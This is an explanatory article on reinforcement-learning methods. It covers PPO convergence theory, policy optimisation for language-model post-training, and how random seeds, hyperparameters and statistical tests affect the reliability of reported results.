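Taking more steps per cycle shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 cycles, a step size of 0.001 and an initial gap $\Delta_0$ of 10, with $R$ and $G$ both set to 1 for illustration.

| Steps per cycle $K$ | Bound on the smallest squared gradient |
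|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 33 |

With a small step size, reusing each batch 300 times improves the bound by a factor of about 200 without any new data. This could explain why PPO tolerates small step sizes. The advantage disappears if the step size is already ideal and training is long, because the bound for plain gradient ascent then falls as $1/M$, while the best bound that depends on reuse falls only as $M^{-2/3}$.

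The main theorem covers sampled data, which PPO shuffles, divides into minibatches and passes over several times. Earlier convergence results for PPO had not covered this reshuffling. With a suitable number of passes, the bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt M$ until it reaches a floor of

$$\frac{12\,\sigma^2}{N} + 12\,T^2\,\Pi_*^2\,\delta^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions per batch, $T$ the episode length, $\Pi_*$ the largest length of the score function and $\delta$ the bias of the advantage estimates. Larger batches reduce only the part with $\sigma^2$. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a score bound of 1 and a critic bias of just 0.01, the other part is 1,200.

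### What the PPO theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a score function that is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in $\theta$. As with REINFORCE, a neural policy generally meets the conditions on the score function only if its weights stay bounded, which PPO does not enforce. The theorem also assumes a critic whose estimates are bounded and whose bias never exceeds $\delta$. Döring and colleagues call this assumption undesirable but unavoidable given the current theory of deep learning. The theorem therefore does not analyze the part of PPO that resembles DQN, in which a neural network learns to predict returns.

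Unlike PPO, the algorithm in the theorem keeps the factor $\gamma^t$, uses plain gradient steps instead of Adam, and clips symmetrically. With symmetric clipping, if a good action has become 30% less likely since the batch began, the algorithm ignores the sample, while PPO still uses it to raise the action's probability.

The theorem's conclusion is also limited because it concerns only the smallest gradient at any point in training, so a run can satisfy it and then move to a worse policy. In the junction example, a run that starts at $p = 0.4$ satisfies it immediately with the lowest possible return. The theorem also doesn't show that clipping helps. In its simplified form, the bound gets worse as the clipping range narrows. Döring and colleagues describe all their constants as huge and see the result's value in the structure it reveals.

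The same paper found a flaw in how PPO usually estimates advantages. Generalized advantage estimation averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with each weight λ times the previous one. Near the end of an episode, the longer estimates do not exist, and the standard formula gives all their weight to the longest one that does. With λ at 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight, but it would get only 8% if the available estimates were weighted in the intended proportions.

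Döring and colleagues made this correction and trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft. Averaged over 20 seeds, the corrected version learned substantially faster. This could not have been predicted from the convergence theorem, because the only information it uses about the advantage estimates is their bounds.

### Training language models

Developers also use PPO and its relatives to train language models. The policy then starts from a capable base model, and a global guarantee has to account for whether training uses what that model can already do. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) offers a theory that does this. It treats a complete response as one action, so each prompt is a single-step problem. It measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to obtain an optimal response, which is $1/\pi(\text{optimal responses})$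 for one prompt. A lower number means better coverage.

They also show that REINFORCE can converge slowly even when the base model has good coverage. Their example has one prompt, a separate parameter for each response, and a base model that gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6, so 26 samples would include an optimal response with 99% probability. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected reward and stay there.

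A policy gradient step can raise the expected reward while making the best response less likely. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. One exact gradient step of size 1 raises the expected reward from 0.820 to 0.831, but the probability of the best response falls from 0.100 to 0.097. The second-best response gains faster because it is more common. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the probability of the optimal response becomes exponentially small while the reward keeps rising. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the reward stays on a long plateau. Because the gradients are exact, there is no sampling noise, so repeating the run from the same base model would reproduce the plateau.

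A penalty on the KL divergence from the base model is a common safeguard, but it does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the coverage has deteriorated.

What does help is to measure the penalty from the most recent policy and to reset this reference after every round. If each round found the exact optimum of its penalised problem, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

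$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. This multiplies the odds of a better response by the same factor whether it is rare or common, as the tabular natural gradient does. Optimal responses therefore never become less likely. The shortfall in reward is at most $\log(\mathcal C)/(\eta t)$, where $\mathcal C$ is the base model's coverage number. With a coverage number of 6 and $\eta = 1$, a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 180 rounds.

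Huang and colleagues then prove global convergence for several algorithms that solve each round only approximately. Their version of PPO without clipping needs on the order of $\mathcal C B^3/\epsilon^3$ gradient steps, ignoring logarithms, where $B$ bounds the size of the features and reward weights. The number of samples is larger by roughly the number of features. The policy must be a softmax over fixed features, and the reward must be an exact weighted sum of the same features. These assumptions would fit a language model only if training left its internal representation unchanged and that representation already determined the reward.

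A second version adds clipping and allows more general policies, but it assumes that some procedure nearly solves the optimisation problem in each round. Clipping limits how much data a round needs but does not make the optimisation easier. The theorem also lets probability ratios vary between 0.14 and 7.4, a much wider range than the 0.8 to 1.2 of a typical PPO setting.

The theory also covers methods that fit the logarithms of probability ratios to rewards by least squares, including one close to the method used to train the Kimi models. Subtracting the average reward makes that method's objective convex for softmax policies over fixed features, but biases the solution towards the previous policy. In the proof, a stronger penalty offsets this bias, but the method then needs more steps.

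Real language-model training departs from these conditions because responses are sequences of tokens, agents take many steps, and training changes the features. The accuracy needed is also an obstacle. For a coverage number of 6 and a shortfall of 0.01, the approximate theorem requires about 250 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of roughly $6 \times 10^{-9}$ from its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, and that many omit the penalty.

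## What changing the random seed tests

No theorem covers DQN or PPO as practitioners run them, so evidence about these methods comes largely from training them again with different seeds. The score of one run depends on five things:

$$Y = F(\text{code},\ h,\ e,\ T,\ \kappa),$$

where $h$ stands for the hyperparameters, $e$ for the task, $T$ for the length of training and $\kappa$ for the seed. In a seed experiment, the researcher keeps the first four fixed and tries several values of $\kappa$. The resulting scores are a sample from a distribution that belongs to that one combination of code, settings, task and training length. The method is robust to the seed, for that combination, if the distribution is narrow.

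More runs shrink the standard error of the mean but do not narrow this distribution. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that deep reinforcement-learning papers often report only the uncertainty of the average, which can make a very unreliable method look stable.

### What the seed controls

A typical deep reinforcement-learning program uses random numbers for four purposes:

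- the network's initial weights;
- exploratory actions;
- the choice or order of the transitions in each minibatch;
- chance events in the environment, such as the starting position or a slip on the warehouse floor.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate random number generator for each purpose so they could vary one while keeping the others fixed. They trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, with five runs per group, and tested each final network on 100 episodes.

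| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor (GPU) | 126.5 | 12% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 7% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |
| Chance events in the game | 29.0 | 38% |

The last group played a harder version of the game, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so its average can't be compared with the others. Five runs are also too few to rank the sources. When Nagarajan and colleagues used the best network from each run instead of the final one, the figure for minibatches rose from 7% to 21%.

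The seed does not control the GPU row. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and in computer arithmetic the order can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A seed also controls only the random number generators that the code passes it to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, the seed determined the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data, so the training examples came in the same order under all three seeds. Haridevan and colleagues deliberately kept the environment's seed fixed in their drone simulations, so their standard deviation of 1.27 between seeds excludes any variation that different environment seeds would have added.

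Leaving out one source of randomness may matter less than one would expect, because the effects of the sources don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. With so few models these estimates are rough, but they suggest that either source alone produces most of the variation.

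Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experience but no other random numbers. If some initial weights were simply better than others, the two scores in a pair should have been correlated, but the average correlation across five control tasks was close to zero. With ten pairs per task, a moderate effect on any single task remains possible, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that some initial weights are better in themselves. It is compatible with the 44% in the table, which measures how much variation the initial weights can cause when everything else is fixed, not their share of the total variation.

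### Why small differences grow

In reinforcement learning, the network's estimates determine which data come next, whereas in supervised learning the training examples are fixed. Suppose two runs of the warehouse cart are identical except for rounding, and two moves have almost equal estimates. The estimate for "left" is higher by a ten-millionth in one run, and the estimate for "right" is higher in the other. The carts then enter different aisles and store and train on different transitions, so their later choices differ more often.

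Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. The agents in their GPU group had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps before rounding changed an action, and that change led to the 12% spread in the table.

Tanaka and Mahmood compared supervised and reinforcement learning by measuring the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs as a share of the possible range. In their supervised experiments on image recognition, the gap never exceeded 5%. On the pendulum task, where about 30% of PPO runs failed, the 5th percentile falls among the failures and the 95th among the successes. This difference may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since nearly every network does well on easy image sets.

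Reinforcement learning does not inevitably amplify small differences. Bjorck and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent from camera images with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On some tasks, a few runs that failed early and never recovered caused most of the variation. In the failed walking runs, the actor's outputs had grown so large that the function limiting actions to between −1 and 1 was almost flat, leaving hardly any gradient to learn from. All runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped. Rescaling the features before the last layer, together with other changes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than two-thirds.

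### Ten runs in two groups

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made seeds a prominent issue with an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were very different, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

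A researcher who had called one group the baseline and the other a new method could have published an improvement that did not exist. This is a serious problem because many papers in the field averaged results over five or fewer runs.

The p-value is much harder to interpret. Henderson and colleagues write that varying the seed created "statistically different distributions", but both groups are samples from the same distribution, so the hypothesis being tested, that their underlying means are equal, is true by construction. With a valid test and a single random split, a p-value this small would occur about once in 625 attempts.

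The way the runs were grouped could explain such a small value. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways. If the scores were 1 to 10, putting the best five in one group and the worst five in the other would give p = 0.001. Islam, Henderson and colleagues had already published the same test result in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) and described the grouping as random. However, they said they wanted to find out whether a significant difference was possible, and they do not state how many groupings they tried.

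The test is also unusual because the published statistics are averages over the whole learning curve. In a single t-test of five scores against five others, the reported t-value of 9.09 would mean a p-value of at most 0.0008. A permutation test, which compares the actual grouping with every other possible one, cannot give a p-value below 0.008 for ten scores. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on a second task, Hopper (p = 0.18). So the experiment shows that two averages of five runs can differ greatly, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

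Islam and colleagues also noticed that several public codebases contained a search for the best random seed. Reporting only the result from that seed hides the variation that a seed experiment is meant to measure.

### Four properties that resemble seed robustness

Seed robustness is easy to confuse with four other properties. Each of them concerns a different change to the experiment.

| Property | What changes | What stays fixed |
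|---|---|---|
| Seed robustness | training seed | code, hyperparameters, task, training length |
| Bitwise reproducibility | nothing | everything, including the seed and the machine |
| Robustness to hyperparameters | settings such as step size or network size | code and task |
| Robustness to the task | physics, map or goal | code and hyperparameters, sometimes the trained policy too |
| Low variation among test episodes | random numbers during testing | the trained policy |

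### Bitwise reproducibility

A program is bitwise reproducible if rerunning it with the same seed gives exactly the same network. This helps with finding bugs and checking other people's results, but results can still vary by any amount between seeds. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, retrained six agents and obtained identical weights every time. Yet across 30 seeds, the success rate of one of the two agent types had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points.

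Fixing the seed is often not enough for reproducibility. Haridevan and colleagues compared their simulator with the usual way of connecting a learning program to the same physics engine, in which messages can arrive late. The usual setup produced trajectories that drifted apart over 100 trials, even with identical starting states. Nagarajan and colleagues ran one deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Repeated runs on the same machine gave identical learning curves, but the curves differed between machines. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adds that third-party libraries may use their own random number generators, which need separate seeds.

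### Robustness to hyperparameters

Henderson and colleagues also trained PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a policy network of two 64-unit layers, the average return over five seeds was 2,790, with a standard error of 62. With layers of 400 and 300 units, the average was 61, with a standard error of 33. The seeds agreed closely in both cases, so someone who had tested only the larger network would have concluded that PPO reliably fails on Hopper.

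The larger policy network probably did not cause the low return by itself. Each update changed its policy about 34 times as much, as measured by the KL divergence, so a smaller step size or a narrower clipping range might have raised the return. Enlarging the value network instead left the return at 2,704, and TRPO's return rose from 2,674 to 2,980 with the same large policy network.

Results also depend on the code, which a seed experiment keeps fixed. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and hyperparameters, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

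Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much a method depends on tuning. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the score on task $e$ with setting $h$, averaged over seeds and rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \operatorname*{mean}_{e}\,\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h\,\operatorname*{mean}_{e} \Gamma(e,h).$$

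The first term allows a separate setting for each task, while the second requires one setting for all of them. Suppose setting A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and setting B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning per task averages 0.85, but either setting alone averages 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO with 625 settings, five simulated robots and 200 runs for each combination, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. Every method of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. For two of the three methods, sensitivity rose more than the score. Some of the apparent progress from such techniques may therefore come from tuning.

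The sensitivity measure is zero if the same setting is best on every task, even if the smallest change to that setting ruins the results. Adkins and colleagues dropped settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and, for the remaining settings, averaged only the runs that did not diverge, which makes those settings look somewhat safer than they are.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the single-setting requirement into a benchmark. They try every hyperparameter setting with a few seeds on every task, choose the one with the best average, and then test it with many new runs. One variant of DQN looked reliable on six small tasks when they tuned it separately for each. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions on two. Both results were averaged over 250 runs, so a lack of seeds cannot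 explain the difference.

Seed robustness depends on the hyperparameters. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with default settings. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so almost none scored near the average of roughly 90. In a comparison of four step sizes, the one with the highest average had neither the best top scores nor the fewest catastrophic failures.

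Results can also vary little between seeds but widely between settings. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compared four methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 7 percentage points, too small to explain why some methods worked over a much broader range of settings than others.

Tuning only the most familiar hyperparameter is risky. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari, but that in continuous control the most important hyperparameter varied with the algorithm and sometimes with the task.

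### Robustness to changes in the task

Seeds that share a task also share its peculiarities. Haridevan and colleagues trained one drone policy to balance a pendulum with fixed physics, and another while the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The first policy had the higher return during training, 428 compared with 398. When they tested both under varying physics, the first scored 440 and the second 643. Training the first policy again with other seeds and the same fixed physics would not have exposed this weakness. (The paper gives no breakdown by training seed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

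Reveron-Fonseca measured the effect of the task separately from that of the seed. The agents had 32 steps to find a red ball on a small grid, seeing only the area in front of them. Some had a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, and others had an ordinary network without memory. There were 30 seeds for each type, 64 test maps and three extra tests of every trained agent. For $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ tests per map, the variance of the average success rate is

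$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}.$$

The last term applies only to claims about maps outside the test set, and it doesn't contain $n_s$. For the agent without memory, $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}$ was 0.091 and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ was 0.003. With 64 maps, its success rate on new maps would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction, even with infinitely many seeds.

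### Variation among test episodes

A trained policy can also score differently from one test to the next, because its actions or the environment are random. If a researcher tests each run only once, this noise looks like variation between seeds. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, test noise made up 16% of the variance between runs for the agent with memory and 37% for the one without. Bjorck and colleagues likewise found that test noise was small compared with the differences between their runs.

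Test noise can account for a much larger share of the variance in other measures. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checks. For the agent with memory, test noise made up 76% of the variance in this classification. Repeating the tests with the same saved networks changed the classification for 8 of the 30 runs, so both more tests per run and more seeds would help here.

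Consistent results across test episodes are not evidence of seed robustness. A policy that fails every episode gives the same result each time, but training with another seed might have produced one that always succeeds.

The same study shows that a result can be robust to the seed while its explanation is wrong. The agent with memory did better on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, with an average lead of 25 percentage points. Most of this advantage came from knowing how many steps had passed, rather than from remembering what it had seen, which was the obvious explanation. Reveron-Fonseca found this by training agents without memory but with a network of the same size, and giving them the step count. They succeeded in 91.7% of episodes on new maps, compared with 95.0% for the agent with memory and 65.1% for the same network without the step count. Every seed in the first comparison had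 the same design flaw, so adding seeds could only have made the wrong explanation look more certain.

### Equal scores from different policies

Runs with different seeds can score almost the same and still produce very different behaviour. If two loading bays are equally far away, the cart may learn to use the left bay in one run and the right bay in another. Both policies earn the same return, but a blocked left aisle would stop only the first.

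Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this directly. They take the policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ from two independent runs and average the difference between their action probabilities over the states that such policies visit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\Big[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Their method makes a policy more random wherever its two critics' value estimates differ, assuming that estimates from separate runs would differ there too. If two runs choose actions by a softmax with temperature $\alpha$, and their Q-values in a state differ by at most $\Delta$, the KL divergence between their action probabilities there is at most $2\Delta/\alpha$. On 18 control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of returns by about half,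 although learning took somewhat more data. Low divergence alone does not make an algorithm good, because one that always produced the same useless policy would have zero divergence.

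## How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose a method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Five runs are enough to estimate its average to within about 6 points. Showing that it beats another method by 2 points takes about 99 runs of each. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs with no failures. The number of seeds needed depends on the claim because each claim concerns a different feature of the score distribution.

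### What an error bar shows

Suppose five runs of the warehouse cart score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The average is 75, and a paper could draw any of these intervals around it:

| Interval | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | 70 to 80 | uncertainty about the average |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 66 to 84 | uncertainty about the average |
| One standard deviation either side | 64 to 86 | spread of individual runs |
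| 95% t-interval | 61 to 89 | uncertainty about the average |
| Tolerance interval | 27 to 123 | where 90% of all possible runs fall, with 95% confidence |

The standard deviation $s$ of these scores is 11.2. The standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, which is 5 for $n = 5$ runs. A 95% confidence interval is constructed so that it would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly normal scores, the t-interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average with five runs, 4.30 with three, and 1.96 with very many. The multiplier is larger with fewer runs because $s$ is itself a less accurate estimate. With five runs, an error bar extending one standard error either side of the average contains the true average only about 63% of the time.

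The statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, builds a confidence interval by resampling the observed scores. With five scores, the researcher draws five at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The method does not assume a normal distribution, but it can only reuse observed scores, and with few runs its intervals tend to be too narrow. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend the bootstrap by default and the t-interval when the scores look normal.

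A tolerance interval describes individual runs and allows for the uncertainty in estimating their spread. The one in the table assumes that scores are normally distributed. Without that assumption, a researcher can use the range from the worst run to the best, but needs 46 runs for this range to contain 90% of the distribution with 95% confidence. With five runs, the confidence is only 8%.

With more runs, the tolerance interval approaches the true spread of outcomes, while the width of the confidence interval, like the standard error, shrinks towards zero. A narrow band around a learning curve may therefore only mean that the researchers did many runs.

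The average may not describe a typical run. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but most agents finished near −450 and a smaller group near −250.

Skewed distributions can also make confidence intervals wrong. On PuddleWorld, where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding puddles, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these about 60% of the time, which leads the researcher to overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. In one such sample, four kinds of interval missed the true average, which Patterson and colleagues had estimated from 250 runs. A Bernstein interval, which makes very few assumptions about the distribution, contained it. But Bernstein intervals are so wide that distinguishing DQN from another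 algorithm took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for bootstrap intervals. On PuddleWorld, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

### Comparing two methods

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, and a researcher runs each $n$ times. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. The researcher calls the difference significant if it exceeds $z_1$ standard errors. With $z_1 = 1.96$, two equally good methods produce a significant difference 5% of the time.

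If the true difference is $\Delta$, the observed difference varies around $\Delta$. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if $\Delta$ lies $z_2 = 0.84$ standard errors above it:

$$\Delta = (z_1 + z_2)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\,(z_1+z_2)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 80% is the power of the experiment, its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

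*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to training language models on tasks such as mathematics and web search. Verma puts the standard deviation between seeds at 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The last column below gives the power of an experiment with three seeds per method, under the same normal approximation.

| True gain | Seeds per method for 80% power | Power with three seeds |
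|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 23% |
| 3 points | 44 | 11% |
| 2 points | 99 | 8% |

With three seeds per method, an observed gain must reach 8 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, any significant gain overstates it at least fourfold, and about one significant result in eleven favours the worse method. If half of all new methods gain 2 points and the other half gain nothing, about 39% of significant results would come from methods with no gain, even though the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

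The formula uses the standard deviation between complete runs. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or the error from a limited set of test questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling of questions alone makes the measured accuracy uncertain by about 4.4 points either way. If every run is tested on the same 500 questions, adding seeds does not reduce this uncertainty.

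The standard deviation is hard to estimate from a pilot study. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. The number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gain then ranges from 6 to about 130.

Reducing the variation can take less compute than adding runs. In Verma's experiments, the standard deviation when training with model weights compressed to 4 bits was about a third of that at 16 bits. For the same claim, this cut the requirement from 56 seeds to about 7. The result would then apply to 4-bit training, and a researcher would still have to argue that it carries over to 16 bits.

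Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced many researchers in the field to this kind of power analysis. They open with two algorithms on HalfCheetah, run with five seeds each. One seems clearly better, and the 95% confidence intervals hardly overlap, yet the two algorithms perform equally well. (The split of ten identical TRPO runs by Henderson and colleagues is a similar case.) For methods whose standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ, they recommend Welch's t-test, which uses

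$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}} .$$

The test assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, an assumption that the two groups of DQN agents on Mountain Car would violate. Colas and colleagues also stress that a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. For example, an experiment with a power of 8% fails to detect a real gain 92% of the time.

Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a test. If two 95% intervals just touch, the difference between the averages is 41% larger than a direct test requires, so the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap slightly. Patterson and colleagues recommend drawing one interval around the difference itself, which also shows how large the improvement may be.

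Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Five algorithms form ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, detecting a 5-point gain in Verma's setting takes 27 seeds per method instead of 16.

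### Using the same seeds for both methods

A researcher can reduce the number of runs by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. If both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of the average difference falls from $2\sigma^2/n$ to

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the 99 seeds per method in the table fall to 10.

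Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations this high in an economic simulation where a government learns to set taxes for 100 households, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations for national income and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both high income and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

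Sharma suggests that the seed mostly determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and that adding a basic income changes little else. I would not expect correlations this high for DQN or PPO on control tasks. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation even between runs of the same algorithm that shared their initial weights and first experience. Those runs did not share later random numbers, but sharing them might not have raised the correlation much, because small differences between runs grow quickly.

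Pairing does little harm when the correlation is zero, but a negative correlation makes the comparison less precise. Two methods run with the same seed can still start from different environment states if the whole program draws from one random number generator, because a method with a larger network uses more numbers to set its initial weights. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment.

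### Selecting runs and settings

All of these calculations assume that the reported runs are a fair sample. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best 5 of 30 runs average about 7 points above the true mean. They also lie close together, so reporting only those runs makes a method look better and more reliable than it is.

Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the published HalfCheetah results of SAC, which came from five seeds. Using 30 seeds and the settings in the SAC paper, they got a lower average and a larger spread than published. Examples in the public code began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. Adding this phase brought the average close to the published value, but the spread was still too large. The closest match came from keeping only the best 5 of the 30 seeds.

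This shows that five published curves are not enough to distinguish a reliable method from a selected sample. It does not establish that the SAC researchers selected their seeds, because five unselected runs sometimes agree closely by luck, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

Tuning hyperparameters on the same seeds that a paper reports has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings with three seeds each, and all 20 have the same true average. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, the best of the 20 observed averages will typically be 5.4 points too high. The method would seem to beat an equally good rival with only one setting by that much. When Patterson and colleagues simulated repeated tuning of DQN on Mountain Car, about 96% of experiments overstated the average of the best setting.

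The usual remedy is to choose the setting with one group of seeds and report its results on new ones. The reported average is then unbiased for that setting, although another setting may have been better. Patterson and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty in the choice. They propose resampling every setting's runs many times and taking the highest average each time. This shows how much the result depends on the choice. However, the average of these maxima is still biased upward because each repetition selects a maximum again, so an unbiased result still requires new seeds.

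### Rankings across 26 Atari games

Benchmarks with many tasks add another difficulty, because researchers have to combine scores from very different games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which each agent gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. They ran five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each. Each run covered all 26 games, so each algorithm produced 2,600 scores. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human player.

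Papers on this benchmark usually averaged each game's score over a few runs and reported the median across games. The published results for the five algorithms came from 5, 10 or 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of the same size from their 100 runs and recalculated the median. The medians varied so much that some published rankings may be wrong. For example, OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

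Agarwal and colleagues also raised SPR's scores by a fixed percentage and compared them with SPR's unchanged scores from another group of runs. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. With no improvement, two groups of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. They conclude that stable medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers consider enough.

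The median is also biased with few runs. Suppose two games have a true score of 0.1 and a third has a true score of 1. The true median is 0.1, but the observed median is usually the higher of two noisy averages around 0.1, so it tends to be too high. For SPR, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's improvement over DrQ.

Some differences between papers came from how they measured scores, and more seeds could not have corrected them. CURL's published results used the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues measured DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

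The main remedy in "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" is the interquartile mean, which pools all scores from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few games with enormous scores can't dominate it as they can the ordinary mean. It also falls sharply if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of the games, whereas the median may not change. For the same number of runs, its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's.

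Agarwal and colleagues calculate these intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game separately so that every resample contains all 26 games. The intervals were fairly accurate with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3. They released the method in a software library called rliable, which also draws performance profiles that show the fraction of all runs scoring above each threshold.

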